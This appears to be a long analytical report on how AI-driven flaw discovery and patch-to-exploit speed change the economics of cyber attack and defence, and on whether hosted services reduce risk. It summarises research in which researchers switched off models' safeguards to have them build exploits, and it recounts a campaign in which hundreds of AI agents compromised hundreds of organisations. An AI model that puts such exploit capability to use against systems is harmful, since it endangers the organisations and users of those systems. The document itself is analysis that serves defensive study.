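Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If each side finds a share *p* of the *N* flaws and the correlation between their finds is *r*, the attacker has *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) flaws that the defender has not found. Every total in the table halves at a correlation of 0.5 and falls to zero at 1, when the defender has found every flaw the attacker has.

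Breunig's rule holds exactly in one extreme case, where a model always finds flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so whoever searches longer finds everything the other side found and more. The attacker then keeps *N* × (*a* − *d*) zero-days, or none if the defender has gone further. With 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 60 against a defender who finds 50 keeps 10, and if the numbers are reversed the attacker keeps none. If the two sides' finds were independent, the attacker would keep 30 in the first case and 20 in the second. The more similar the two sides' searches are, the more it matters who spends more.

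The Linux kernel provides the best evidence that such searches overlap. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026. Most were correct, and the list now got duplicates every day, which had never happened before. In May, Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Under the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI's help should now treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

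These duplicates come from people who report flaws, and attackers may deliberately search differently. Chauvin describes attackers concentrating on parts of a program that fuzzing, an older automated method, doesn't cover. Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells an AI tool for finding flaws, writes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that different tools run on the same code produce lists of flaws that barely overlap. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is consistent with OpenAI's Linux run, in which about two-thirds of the confirmed flaws were not yet under public discussion.

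Vlcek also disagrees that defenders benefit from using the same model as attackers. Both sides find the same flaws at the same time, which he calls a tie. The formula counts a flaw as closed if both sides find it, which assumes that Marlow installs the fix before the attack.

### Can defenders run out of flaws to find?

Chauvin describes the shift from low to high coverage as a move from "sparse" to "dense" search. Finding flaws used to take so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's software and seldom found the same flaws. Fuzzing didn't change this, because somebody has to set it up for each program. AI models can search almost any program with little preparation, so defenders could for the first time come close to finding every flaw.

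Chauvin guesses that AI and older tools have found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs Mythos searched. If so, defenders of those programs are well past the halfway point, but they aren't yet safer than before. If attackers also found 75% of the flaws, independently, they would keep about 19 zero-days per 100 flaws, four times as many as when both sides had found 5%. If attackers had only weaker tools and found 20%, they would keep five. An early start with a strong model can therefore spare defenders much of the dangerous middle stage.

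Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds flaws during the search, but real programs change every week. If defenders find 95 of 100 flaws and programmers then add 40 more, the attacker has 45 to look for. Chauvin expects companies to search new code before they release it, so outsiders never get to search the faulty version. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would win decisively if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

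The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, doubts that defenders will ever run out of flaws to find. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes the supply of flaws in complex software as effectively inexhaustible under present development methods, so more powerful tools would keep finding more. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, helped uncover over 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects in 2026, on top of thousands that other AI systems had already flagged. That is closer to what CNAS expected, but searching code that nobody had properly checked before would produce the same surge even if the supply were about to run out.

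Exploit prices are also ambiguous. According to Vlcek, the highest price that brokers paid rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now $7 million to $9 million. He takes this to mean that AI hasn't made valuable flaws easy to find. It may also mean that phone makers have fixed so many flaws that few remain, which would be a success for defenders. Either way, these prices are weak evidence about ordinary business software, where an exploit sells for far less.

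### When defence attracts more attack

The analysis so far treats each side's spending as fixed, but real attackers respond to what defenders do. In *The Adversarial Discount*, James Bono models this response as a contest in which the chance of a break-in equals attack strength divided by the sum of attack and defence strength.

Suppose attack strength is 0.2 and defence strength is 0.8, so the chance of a break-in is 20%. The defender buys AI that raises defence strength fourfold, to 3.2, and the chance falls to 6%. The attacker then buys AI too, which doubles attack strength to 0.4, and the chance rises to 11%. But the attacker's AI also learns to get round the defender's AI. If it halves what the defender's AI added, defence strength falls to 2.0 and the chance rises to 17%. This loss of effectiveness is called the adversarial discount. The defender is still better off with AI, because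 the chance would have been 33% if only the attacker had bought it.

Defensive spending can therefore increase the attacker's incentive to spend, because there is more defence to wear down. In Bono's model, the attacker's optimal investment rises at first as the defender spends more, then falls once the defence is strong enough to make attacks unprofitable. Under his assumptions, the race settles at the same point whatever each side starts with. That point favours the defender if the discount is small, but both sides spend heavily if it is large. A defender who starts late reaches the same point but suffers more break-ins along the way.

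Bono finds that sharing information can matter more than buying stronger AI. His arms race ratio compares how much an extra unit of attack raises the danger with how much an extra unit of defence lowers it, and a ratio below 1 favours the defender. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a company with one system to protect. If the company has ten systems and divides the same team of analysts among them, the ratio rises to 5. It drops back to 0.5 if warnings from each system fully help to protect the others. With 10% sharing the ratio is 2.6, and with 50% it is 0.9, which slightly favours the defender.

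These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the systems are all alike, sharing costs nothing, and analysts' attention is the bottleneck. The last is less true where software processes the warnings automatically. Bono did not fit the model to real attacks. He also acknowledges that shared warnings can't prevent the first break-in at a supplier and only help defenders spot what the attacker does afterwards.

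Bono extends the argument to many companies without deriving it formally. If Marlow improves its defences, attackers may move on to another tile company, so some of Marlow's spending shifts the harm without reducing it. Companies acting alone would therefore spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection. Murphy and Stone's concern about firms that spend almost nothing suggests that not every company will overspend on private defence.

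### Making an attack not worth trying

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* examines how much a defender has to spend to make the attacker give up. In the paper, Majumdar and Chavan describe a race between the two to find a single flaw. The system is compromised only if the attacker finds the flaw first, and it stays compromised until somebody repairs it.

The attacker gives up when

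discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of searching

In the model's standard example, the right-hand side equals 4. A defender whose discovery and repair rates are both 1 falls short, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Raising either rate to 4, or both to 2, would deter the attacker. Fast repair deters because an attacker earns less from a break-in that lasts an hour than from one that lasts a month.

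Cheaper inference lowers the cost of searching. If attacks cost half as much, the right-hand side doubles to 8, and a defender who changes nothing loses about 65% of the time. But the defender's searches may get cheaper too. At a price of 1 per unit, raising discovery from 1 to 4 costs 3. After prices halve for both sides, raising it from 1 to 8 costs 3.5. The cost of deterrence therefore barely changes, much as Breunig predicted.

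If repair depends on staff, its cost doesn't fall with the price of tokens. Deterring the attacker through repair alone would cost 3 before the price cut and 7 after it. Cheap inference therefore favours defenders who can use tokens instead of staff for repair as well as search.

Deterrence may also cost more than the break-ins it prevents. A defender can then rationally accept some break-ins and still benefit from better repair. In two of the simulated cases, the attacker succeeded a third of the time, but the expected time under compromise was 0.33 with better discovery alone and 0.20 with both better discovery and better repair.

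Majumdar and Chavan designed their model for AI systems, where an attack may be a cleverly worded prompt, so it fits ordinary software only loosely. The model also assumes that the attacker can see the defender's investment in advance, which a criminal looking at Marlow usually can't. Their analysis of testing is also relevant to the dispute between Chauvin and CNAS. If the list of possible attacks is finite, continued testing eventually covers all of it, provided that repairs work and last. If the list keeps growing, defenders can eventually cover any particular attack, but there may always be some attack they haven't covered yet.

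### Clear success and cheap mistakes

All these models assume that both sides can turn spending into results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an objection from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's agent can check whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't, but a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer. The defender's agent also makes its mistakes on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent.

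Defenders can tolerate fewer errors than attackers. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a month to a company's systems and gets 99% of them right still makes ten mistakes, any of which could stop the payroll. An attacker's agent can fail 99% of the time and still break in ten times in 1,000 attempts. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which makes defence slower and more expensive to automate.

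AISI's research on token budgets supports part of this. According to The Decoder, extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and barely helps where feedback is missing or late. If attackers get better feedback than defenders of a live network, the same extra spending should help the attackers more.

The argument is weaker for software makers. Mozilla's system could test each suspected flaw on a copy of Firefox, where a mistake harms nobody. Defenders get some of the attacker's advantages when they work on code before release, but lose them when they change a running network. Marlow does almost no work on unreleased code and has to make many changes to its running network.

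Mistakes can hurt attackers too, because a noisy failed attempt can alert a security team. A spy who wants to stay hidden for months can't ignore 990 failures. Chismon's argument fits criminals who attack many firms at once better than it fits patient intruders.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts. The NCSC's framework for judging more ambitious uses is based on an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one suspicious address for an hour would be low-risk by most of these measures, unlike rewriting the rules for the whole network. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, is more optimistic and describes using AI to harden systems and detect threats.

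The NCSC is also building the agents that Chismon says are not yet ready to rely on. Computer Weekly reports that under its plan for Cyber Shield, attacking and defending agents would find and fix weaknesses together, without necessarily needing a person to step in. Chismon says making such actions safe is still an unsolved problem, and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on it. Meanwhile, he advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

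### Paying to defend everything

Even if defensive agents were reliable, defenders might have to buy more agents than attackers. Older security software cost a lot to write but almost nothing to run on one more computer, which suited organisations with thousands of computers to protect. An AI agent costs money every time it runs. CNAS warns that the cost of defence could therefore grow with the size of the network, while an attacker can choose a small part of it to target.

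Suppose a thorough AI check costs $168 per system, the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy. A company with 1,000 systems would pay $168,000 for one round of checks. An attacker who picks ten of those systems would pay $1,680. The checks help only if they find what the attacker would find, and the company has to repeat them whenever its systems or the models change.

CNAS made this argument in September 2025, when models could manage only parts of a simulated attack. It expected the cost of the best tools to matter most against well-funded attackers. Since then, a whole attack on a small network has turned out to be cheap enough that even Marlow could afford the same check. CNAS also noted that the price of a given level of ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so defenders who can wait get last year's best tools cheaply, though they are still exposed to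 attackers who don't wait.

Much depends on how many organisations can share the cost of defence. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, but its results can protect most of the world's servers. Nobody else will pay to check the settings on Marlow's payroll database, and checking another company's settings won't find Marlow's mistakes. CNAS's warning therefore applies much more to each organisation's own settings and accounts than to widely used code. Many of the attackers in autumn 2026 also got in through those settings and accounts.

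When CNAS wrote its report, it still thought that AI tended to help defenders on balance. AI can respond to intrusions at machine speed and watch a large network continuously, and defenders can pool their data, which attackers working in secret often can't. CNAS devoted more space to how this could reverse because the consequences would be serious, and said the extra space didn't mean the evidence for a reversal was stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats the balance as unsettled, since a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

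## Do faster exploits favour hosted services?

When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. That used to take a specialist days or weeks, which gave customers some time to update. If AI can do this in hours, customers who haven't yet installed the fix are at greater risk. A hosted provider can update its whole service at once, so its advantage over a firm like Marlow Tiles that runs its own mail server would grow.

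### Sixty days or two

Suppose 1,000 firms run the same mail software on their own servers, and every 30 days half of the firms that still lack a fix install it. The share still exposed *t* days after the release is then

share exposed = 0.5^(*t*/30)

If attackers need 60 days to build a working exploit, 25% of the firms are still exposed when the attacks begin, compared with about 95% if attackers need two days. The faster exploit nearly quadruples the number of possible victims, even though the firms patch at the same speed.

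Patching somewhat faster would not offset much faster exploits. If the firms halved the number exposed every 15 days, an attacker who needed 60 days would find about 60 of the 1,000 still exposed, but one who needed two days would find 912. To limit the two-day attacker to 250 victims, half of the firms still exposed would have to patch each day.

A firm's risk also depends on how long it stays exposed after the attacks begin. In this example, half the firms install a fix within 30 days, but the average is about 43 days because a few firms take very long. Firms still exposed when the attacks begin need another 43 days on average, so the average exposure to attacks across all 1,000 firms is 43 days multiplied by the share still exposed at that point. The last column assumes that a hosted provider installs the fix everywhere on the day it exists.

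| Attacks begin | Self-hosting firms exposed at that point | Average days under threat, self-hosted | Average days under threat, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the fix | 25% | 11 | 0 |
| 30 days after the fix | 50% | 22 | 0 |
| 7 days after the fix | 85% | 37 | 0 |
| 2 days after the fix | 95% | 41 | 0 |
| 7 days before the fix | 100% | 50 | 7 |

The provider's lead grows from 11 days to 41 as the start of attacks moves from day 60 to day 2. It barely grows if attacks start even earlier, because the provider's customers are also exposed when attacks begin before a fix exists, and quick patching can shorten such a zero-day attack but can't prevent it.

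### Anthropic's tests on published fixes

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how quickly models can turn a fix into an exploit. (An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public.) They gave six models the published fixes for 18 security flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits.

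Firefox is close to a best case for defenders because it downloads its own updates. Even so, Mozilla's fixes appeared in its public code a median of 19 days before a release contained them, and until then users had nothing to install. Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the fixed version came out. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

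Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so in a second test the team gave Mythos Preview only the compiled program and Microsoft's public notices for 21 Windows flaws. It built eight exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service for company computers typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices. The team estimates that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

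The results also undermine the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. An administrator at Marlow who relied on the ratings and postponed those updates would have had less time than the ratings implied.

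These results don't translate directly into break-ins. The Firefox exploits worked against a single component, without the browser's other defences. The Windows flaws only help an attacker who already has limited access to a machine gain full control. Real attackers also have to find targets and avoid detection. The team had also switched off the models' safeguards. Mythos Preview got no exploit from more than half of the fixes, though it had only three attempts per flaw at each stage.

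### How quickly real attackers move

A campaign launched on 31 August 2026 closely matched the example above. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, reports that a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices run on their own servers. The two flaws involved had been public for four days, a point at which 91% of firms in the example would still lack a fix. The agents reached their first victim in under four hours, and the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap open-weight model.

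Google has since found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

Statistics covering many flaws are harder to interpret. Google found that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the average was minus seven days by 2025. A negative number means that attackers struck before the patch came out.

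That average could be negative even if most attacks came after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws 12 days after the patch and a tenth 180 days before it, the average would be about minus seven days. Attackers did exploit one Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so something else must explain most of the fall in the average up to then.

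*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the median, which a few extreme cases can't distort. Among 495 flaws that attackers were first known to use in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier periods. Exploitation therefore seems to have sped up mostly among flaws that attackers took more than a month to use.

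Garrity's median of eighty days is not directly comparable with Pogorelec's report that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of publication. Garrity's figure covers an earlier period and includes old flaws that attackers had ignored until 2026, which lengthen the median. Rapid7, the company behind the 71%, also found a sharp rise before Mythos Preview existed, from 71 newly published serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2024 to 146 in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026).

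The most useful number for choosing between hosted and self-hosted software is how many flaws attackers exploit shortly after a fix is released, because a provider's speed matters most for those flaws. Anthropic's tests show that AI can help attackers exploit many more flaws that quickly. Garrity's count shows that this hadn't happened by June 2026, although the print-server campaign came two months later.

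### How quickly organisations patch

The assumption that half of the remaining unpatched firms patch every 30 days was made only for convenience. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) has data from more than 10,000 organisations on flaws that the American agency CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. Qualys counts each copy of a flaw on each machine and records the share of copies still open after CISA lists the flaw.

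| Days | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 | Still open in the 30-day example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 28 | 27% | 35% | 52% |
| 91 | 15% | 21% | 12% |
| 182 | 9% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 364 | 5% | 9% | under 0.1% |

Real organisations patch faster than in the example during the first month, but far more slowly after three months. They reach the easy machines quickly and may never reach some of the others. After a year, 9% of the copies, about 47 million, were still unpatched. An attacker with a two-day-old exploit benefits from the unpatched copies at the top of the table, and one who tries every old flaw benefits from those at the bottom.

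Qualys, though, starts counting when CISA lists a flaw, not when the fix comes out. The listing can come long after the fix, so some organisations had extra time to patch. About 86% of copies were still open on the day of listing in 2025. The share open two days after a fix is probably higher than the share open two days after a listing, and the example's 95% may not be far off.

The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days in 2025, while the number of copies to fix rose 78% in a year, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells patching tools. The company's conclusion that customers need more automation suits its business, but a rising workload with steady speed would produce a curve like this one.

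Other counts give much longer times. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws, down from 38%, and took a median of 43 days to do so, up from 32, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Fixing a flaw on one machine takes less time than fixing every copy an organisation has, and one forgotten machine is enough for a break-in, as happened at Equifax. The credit-rating company Moody's put the median for exploited flaws at 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Qualys supplied data for Verizon's study, so Qualys and Verizon are not independent sources.

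Garrity notes that CISA's latest directive asks American federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws within as little as three days. Seven days after flaws were listed, more than two-thirds of instances at the organisations in Qualys's data were still unpatched.

### What a provider's speed depends on

None of these figures separates hosted providers from everyone else, so the zeros in the hosted column remain an assumption. A provider that sends a faulty update to all its customers at once could stop all of them working, so a careful one tries it on a few first. Chauvin cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted computers around the world in 2024, as an example of why administrators hesitate to install updates.

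A provider that writes its own software can finish this before it publishes anything, so attackers have no fix to study until every customer is safe. But a typical hosted service also runs on operating systems, databases and other shared components that outsiders write, and Park and Shih point out that every software owner now has to install other people's patches faster than it used to. For a flaw in Linux, the provider has to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, just as Marlow does, though the provider is probably quicker.

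Open-source projects also often keep a flaw secret among a few people while they prepare the fix, and the secret can leak. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw well before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. Ezra and Zhang describe a leak in October of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use. Attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix appeared. Hosted websites that use PHP needed the same fix as self-hosted ones.

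"Hosted" also covers arrangements that leave the patching to the customer. If Marlow rents a server from a cloud company and installs its own mail software, Marlow still has to install the updates. Systems for managing websites, such as WordPress, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count, and many of those flaws were in add-ons. A firm that pays somebody to host its website may still be responsible for updating the add-ons.

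Automatic updates can give self-hosting customers much of a provider's speed advantage. A program that updates itself overnight gets patches within hours of their release, whoever owns the server. An update might break something, but Marlow runs the same risk with a hosted service, where it also has no say in the timing. The patch-speed argument for moving to a hosted service is therefore weakest for programs that update themselves safely, and strongest where updates need testing or a planned shutdown, or where nobody on the staff feels responsible for them.

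Chauvin notes that some systems rarely or never get updates, including industrial devices, older hardware that software projects no longer support, and programs whose developers have abandoned them. Most of these systems can't move to a hosted provider anyway.

### Code that the attacker can't read

Another claimed advantage of hosting is that attackers never get a copy of the program. They can read the source code of open-source software. For closed software that customers install, they have only the compiled version, which is harder to understand. They have neither for a hosted service, so they have to learn about it by sending requests to the live system, where the provider might notice.

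AI is eroding the protection that software gets from being shipped in compiled form. Schneier expects that models will soon find flaws in a shipped product without its source code. Anthropic's results also suggest this. Working without the source code, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of 21 Windows flaws, compared with eight of 18 in Firefox, where it could read the source. The two sets of flaws are too different for an exact comparison. In both tests the model also started from a fix that pointed to the flaw, and finding an unknown flaw in a compiled program is harder. A hosted service should keep more of its protection, because attackers have no copy of the program for a model to take apart.

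Cal.com closed its production code in April 2026 for this reason. Pumfleet compared open source to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault" and wrote that the company hoped to return to open source one day. Cal.com had tried several AI security tools, and each found different flaws, so the company couldn't be sure which parts of its code were safe.

People still have the copies they downloaded before Cal.com closed its code, so the change protects the company only as far as the private version differs from the old public one. Pumfleet says the company had already rewritten major parts, including the login system. Customers can also still host the software themselves. Large customers who do so get the code through a private channel, according to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source*, while users of the free community edition run it at their own risk. A firm of Marlow's size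 might choose the hosted version simply because the alternative now looks neglected.

Critics reply that closing the code also shuts out friendly reviewers. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *What makes you so sure that closed-source companies won't run those same* argued that a closed program has one good Samaritan and an open one has many. Others in the thread answered that a company can scan its own code, and that relying on strangers' goodwill is risky.

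The formula for the flaws that only the attacker finds, *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*), can show when closing the code helps defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each reviewer, searching independently, finds 20% of them. If the code is open and five friendly reviewers search it, they find 67% of the flaws between them. Attackers who find 30% then have about ten flaws the defenders missed. If the code is closed, the company searches alone and finds 20%. Attackers who find only 10% then have eight flaws the company missed, slightly fewer than with open code. If AI lets them find 15% without the source, they have 12, which is more than with open code. If the company closes its code and also buys five different scans, an attacker who finds 10% has only about three.

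These percentages are invented, but they show that the answer depends on what the company does after it closes the code. Companies that would have received little outside help lose little by closing their code. Popular projects lose more, particularly now that AI developers pay for reviews of open code. Five AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded $12.5 million in grants for open-source security in March 2026, according to WhyOps, a company blog that criticised Cal.com's decision.

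WhyOps also reports that in January 2026, when the code for Cal.com's hosted service was still public, a security firm's AI reviewer found flaws in the service that would have let an attacker take over accounts completely. Cal.com's critics can argue that a friendly reviewer found the flaws because the code was open, though Cal.com can reply that an attacker could have found them the same way.

### Watching many customers and paying once

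Software on a customer's own premises is often hard to monitor. Kutscher describes spies who hide in VPN devices and routers, which usually can't run standard security software. One type of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the attackers got in was gone by the time anyone looked.

A provider can keep longer records for all its customers, and an attack on one of them can warn it to protect the rest. Large providers also see more attacks. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the flaws were disclosed, which a company with one website could hardly have noticed. But a provider's monitoring works less well against an intruder with a stolen login, who looks like an ordinary customer. Kutscher reports that attackers have used stolen logins to take data from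 hosted services.

Hosting also spreads the work of patching across customers. The median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 known-exploited flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. If each one took Marlow three hours to read about, test and install, that would be 48 hours a year. A provider with 5,000 customers could spend a hundred times as long on the same flaws, 4,800 hours, and still spend less than an hour per customer.

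The provider doesn't have to spend those hours, though. Park and Shih write that some large vendors have got away with poor security programmes even after customers were publicly harmed. A customer usually can't inspect the provider's patching, and the provider may keep any money it saves on patching as profit. Marlow would gain from the shared budget only if the provider chose to spend it well or a contract forced it to.

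### The SharePoint attacks

In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through linked flaws in SharePoint Server, Microsoft's document-sharing software for customers who run it themselves. Microsoft said that SharePoint Online, its hosted version, was not affected. The comparison is unusually direct because one company makes both versions and many organisations had to choose between them.

Faster patching explains only part of the difference. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used the flaws before Microsoft had a fix, and three more joined after the patches came out in late July. One group used the flaws to install ransomware. A customer who patched on the first day would have avoided the three late groups but not the early ones. Hosted customers escaped the early groups too, so something other than patch speed protected them, perhaps differences between the two versions.

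SharePoint was also one of the three programs whose flaws led to the most break-ins in Mandiant's 2025 cases. The other two were SAP NetWeaver and Oracle's E-Business Suite, according to Particle.news' *M‑Trends 2026 Finds 22‑Second Handoffs, Exploit‑Led Breaches and a Vishing Spike* (2026). Customers commonly run these business systems themselves and are slow to patch them because so much depends on them.

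Lists of this kind are biased against self-hosted software. A flaw in a program that customers install gets an entry in the public catalogue because customers need to know to act. A provider that finds a flaw in its own service can often fix it without telling anyone, so researchers may never count it. Attackers also enter hosted services through stolen passwords and tokens, which Mandiant counts separately. A fair comparison would divide all break-ins for each kind of software, however they started, by the number of organisations using it.

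### What insurers' claims can show

Insurers are well placed to make that comparison because they know which customers run their own mail servers or remote-access devices and which ones later file claims. At-Bay and Coalition, two American cyber insurers, have reported that customers with certain self-managed or exposed remote-access devices file claims more often than other customers. But firms choose how to run their software, and those that choose differently may also differ in other ways that affect their risk.

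Suppose that careful firms file claims at a rate of 1% a year and careless firms at 5%, and that using hosted email affects neither rate. Firms with their own mail servers will have a claim rate of 4% if three-quarters of them are careless, and firms with hosted email will have a rate of 2% if a quarter of them are. Hosted email would then seem to halve the risk, although moving a careless firm to it would not lower that firm's claim rate.

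The bias could also go the other way. Firms with valuable secrets may insist on running their own servers and attract more determined attackers, or they may have better security staff. Insurers refuse some applicants and make others improve their security first, so the worst-run servers may never appear in the figures. A ransom is more likely to lead to a claim than a quiet data theft is.

Comparing firms of the same size, in the same industry and with the same security measures would remove some of this. Studying firms that had to move to a hosted service for reasons unrelated to their security would be better still. When a maker ends support for the version that customers run themselves, many of them, careful and careless, move at about the same time. If their insurance claims then fell compared with those of similar firms that did not move, hosting would be the likely reason. For remote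 access, insurers would also have to separate the effect of hosting from that of removing an exposed device.

### Are customers moving?

Even if hosted services are safer, there is little evidence that customers are moving to them for that reason. The clearest forecast comes from Park and Shih, who expected in May 2026 that AI-driven flaw discovery would cause a "flight to perceived safety" among buyers. They based this belief on how buyers behave and gave no figures for how many had moved.

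They also forecast something slightly different, that buyers will favour established organisations over small ones, and they include big open-source projects such as Linux among the winners. A company that drops an obscure program for Linux and runs it on its own servers would fit the prediction without moving to a hosted service. Their other main point is that AI-written replacements for hosted software will arrive more slowly, because anyone who builds one has to patch it too. If so, AI's effect is partly to keep customers on the hosted services they already use, which wouldn't show up as migration.

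Park and Shih write as investors in security companies. If they are right that many buyers mainly want someone to blame, a customer might move to a large provider because of the headlines about Mythos without asking how quickly the provider patches. They expect only the more diligent buyers to look closely at patching speed.

Cal.com's decision doesn't fill the gap, since it shows a supplier changing what it offers. Customers may then move to its hosted version because the free edition has become less attractive, and a count of hosted accounts wouldn't separate them from customers who moved because they were worried about AI.

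Qualys's records offer weak evidence against a large early move to hosted services. The number of known-exploited flaws on customers' machines rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of organisations grew only modestly. A large move to hosted services should have slowed the rise in flaws. But the number of listed flaws was also growing, and the data end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

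Companies were already moving to hosted software for convenience and cost, so migration figures from 2026 would need to be compared with those from earlier years. If the hosted share of business email had been growing by three percentage points a year and grew by three again in 2026, there would be no visible effect from AI. If it grew by six, there would be three extra points to explain, and price changes or the end of support for an old product might account for some of them. Surveys could help if they asked customers to name their main reason for moving before mentioning security. If a hosting company's questionnaire listed "protection from AI attacks" among ten boxes to tick, many customers would probably tick it whether or not it was their main reason.

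Customers may also decide that the reason to move to a hosted service won't last. Chauvin expects the search for flaws to favour defenders in the long run, but predicts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 while updates are slow to reach users. Moving a large company's email or accounting system can take a year or more, so a company that started because of the Mythos announcement might finish when that transition was nearly over.

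## What are the risks of relying on a few hosted providers?

Customers who move to hosted services may suffer fewer breaches on average but face larger disasters. Suppose 1,000 firms like Marlow Tiles run their own mail servers, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. Attackers then breach about 20 of them in a typical year and almost never more than 35. If all 1,000 firms instead use one provider, with a 0.5% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer, the average falls to 5 firms a year, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 are breached together.

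| Arrangement | Average victims per year | How often a breach happens | Victims when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate servers | 20 | every year | about 20 |
| One provider | 5 | one year in 200 | 1,000 |
| Ten independent providers with 100 customers each | 5 | about one year in 20 | usually 100 |

The single provider has about a 22% chance of at least one such disaster in 50 years. On average it is still four times safer, so it is the worse choice only if a firm suffers more than four times as much in a mass breach as it would if breached alone. That could happen if there are too few security specialists to help every victim promptly. If the country's specialists can repair 50 firms a month, they can help 20 victims a year immediately, but the last of 1,000 firms breached together would wait more than a year and a half.

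### A bigger prize

The 0.5% may rise, because a provider with many customers is worth more to an attacker. An attacker who could afford £30 per attempt on Marlow could afford £30,000 per attempt on a provider with 1,000 customers, if the odds of success were the same and the breach brought in as much from each customer as from Marlow. That would pay for about 230 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy.

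A gang that couldn't bargain with 1,000 firms separately can bargain once with the provider they share. After a 2026 breach of the teaching platform Canvas, its operator, Instructure, announced an agreement with the intruder covering data from thousands of schools and universities. Instructure didn't say whether it had paid, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* (2026). Concentration can therefore make it easier for attackers to turn access into money, as well as increasing how much they gain.

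If the extra attacks raised the provider's yearly chance of a breach to 2%, the average number of victims would return to 20 a year. Customers would lose the whole benefit of moving and still face the risk of a disaster. But the provider can also spend more on defence as it grows, so the outcome depends on whether its spending or the attackers' has more effect.

Customers can do little about a break-in that reaches them through a supplier. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono argues that when a supplier is compromised, the damage can pass to its customers automatically. He criticises earlier models of how attacks spread for assuming that a firm is as well protected against a compromised neighbour as against a stranger.

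### When the provider fails

In May and June 2023 intruders read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, through Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, attributes the attack to a group linked to China.

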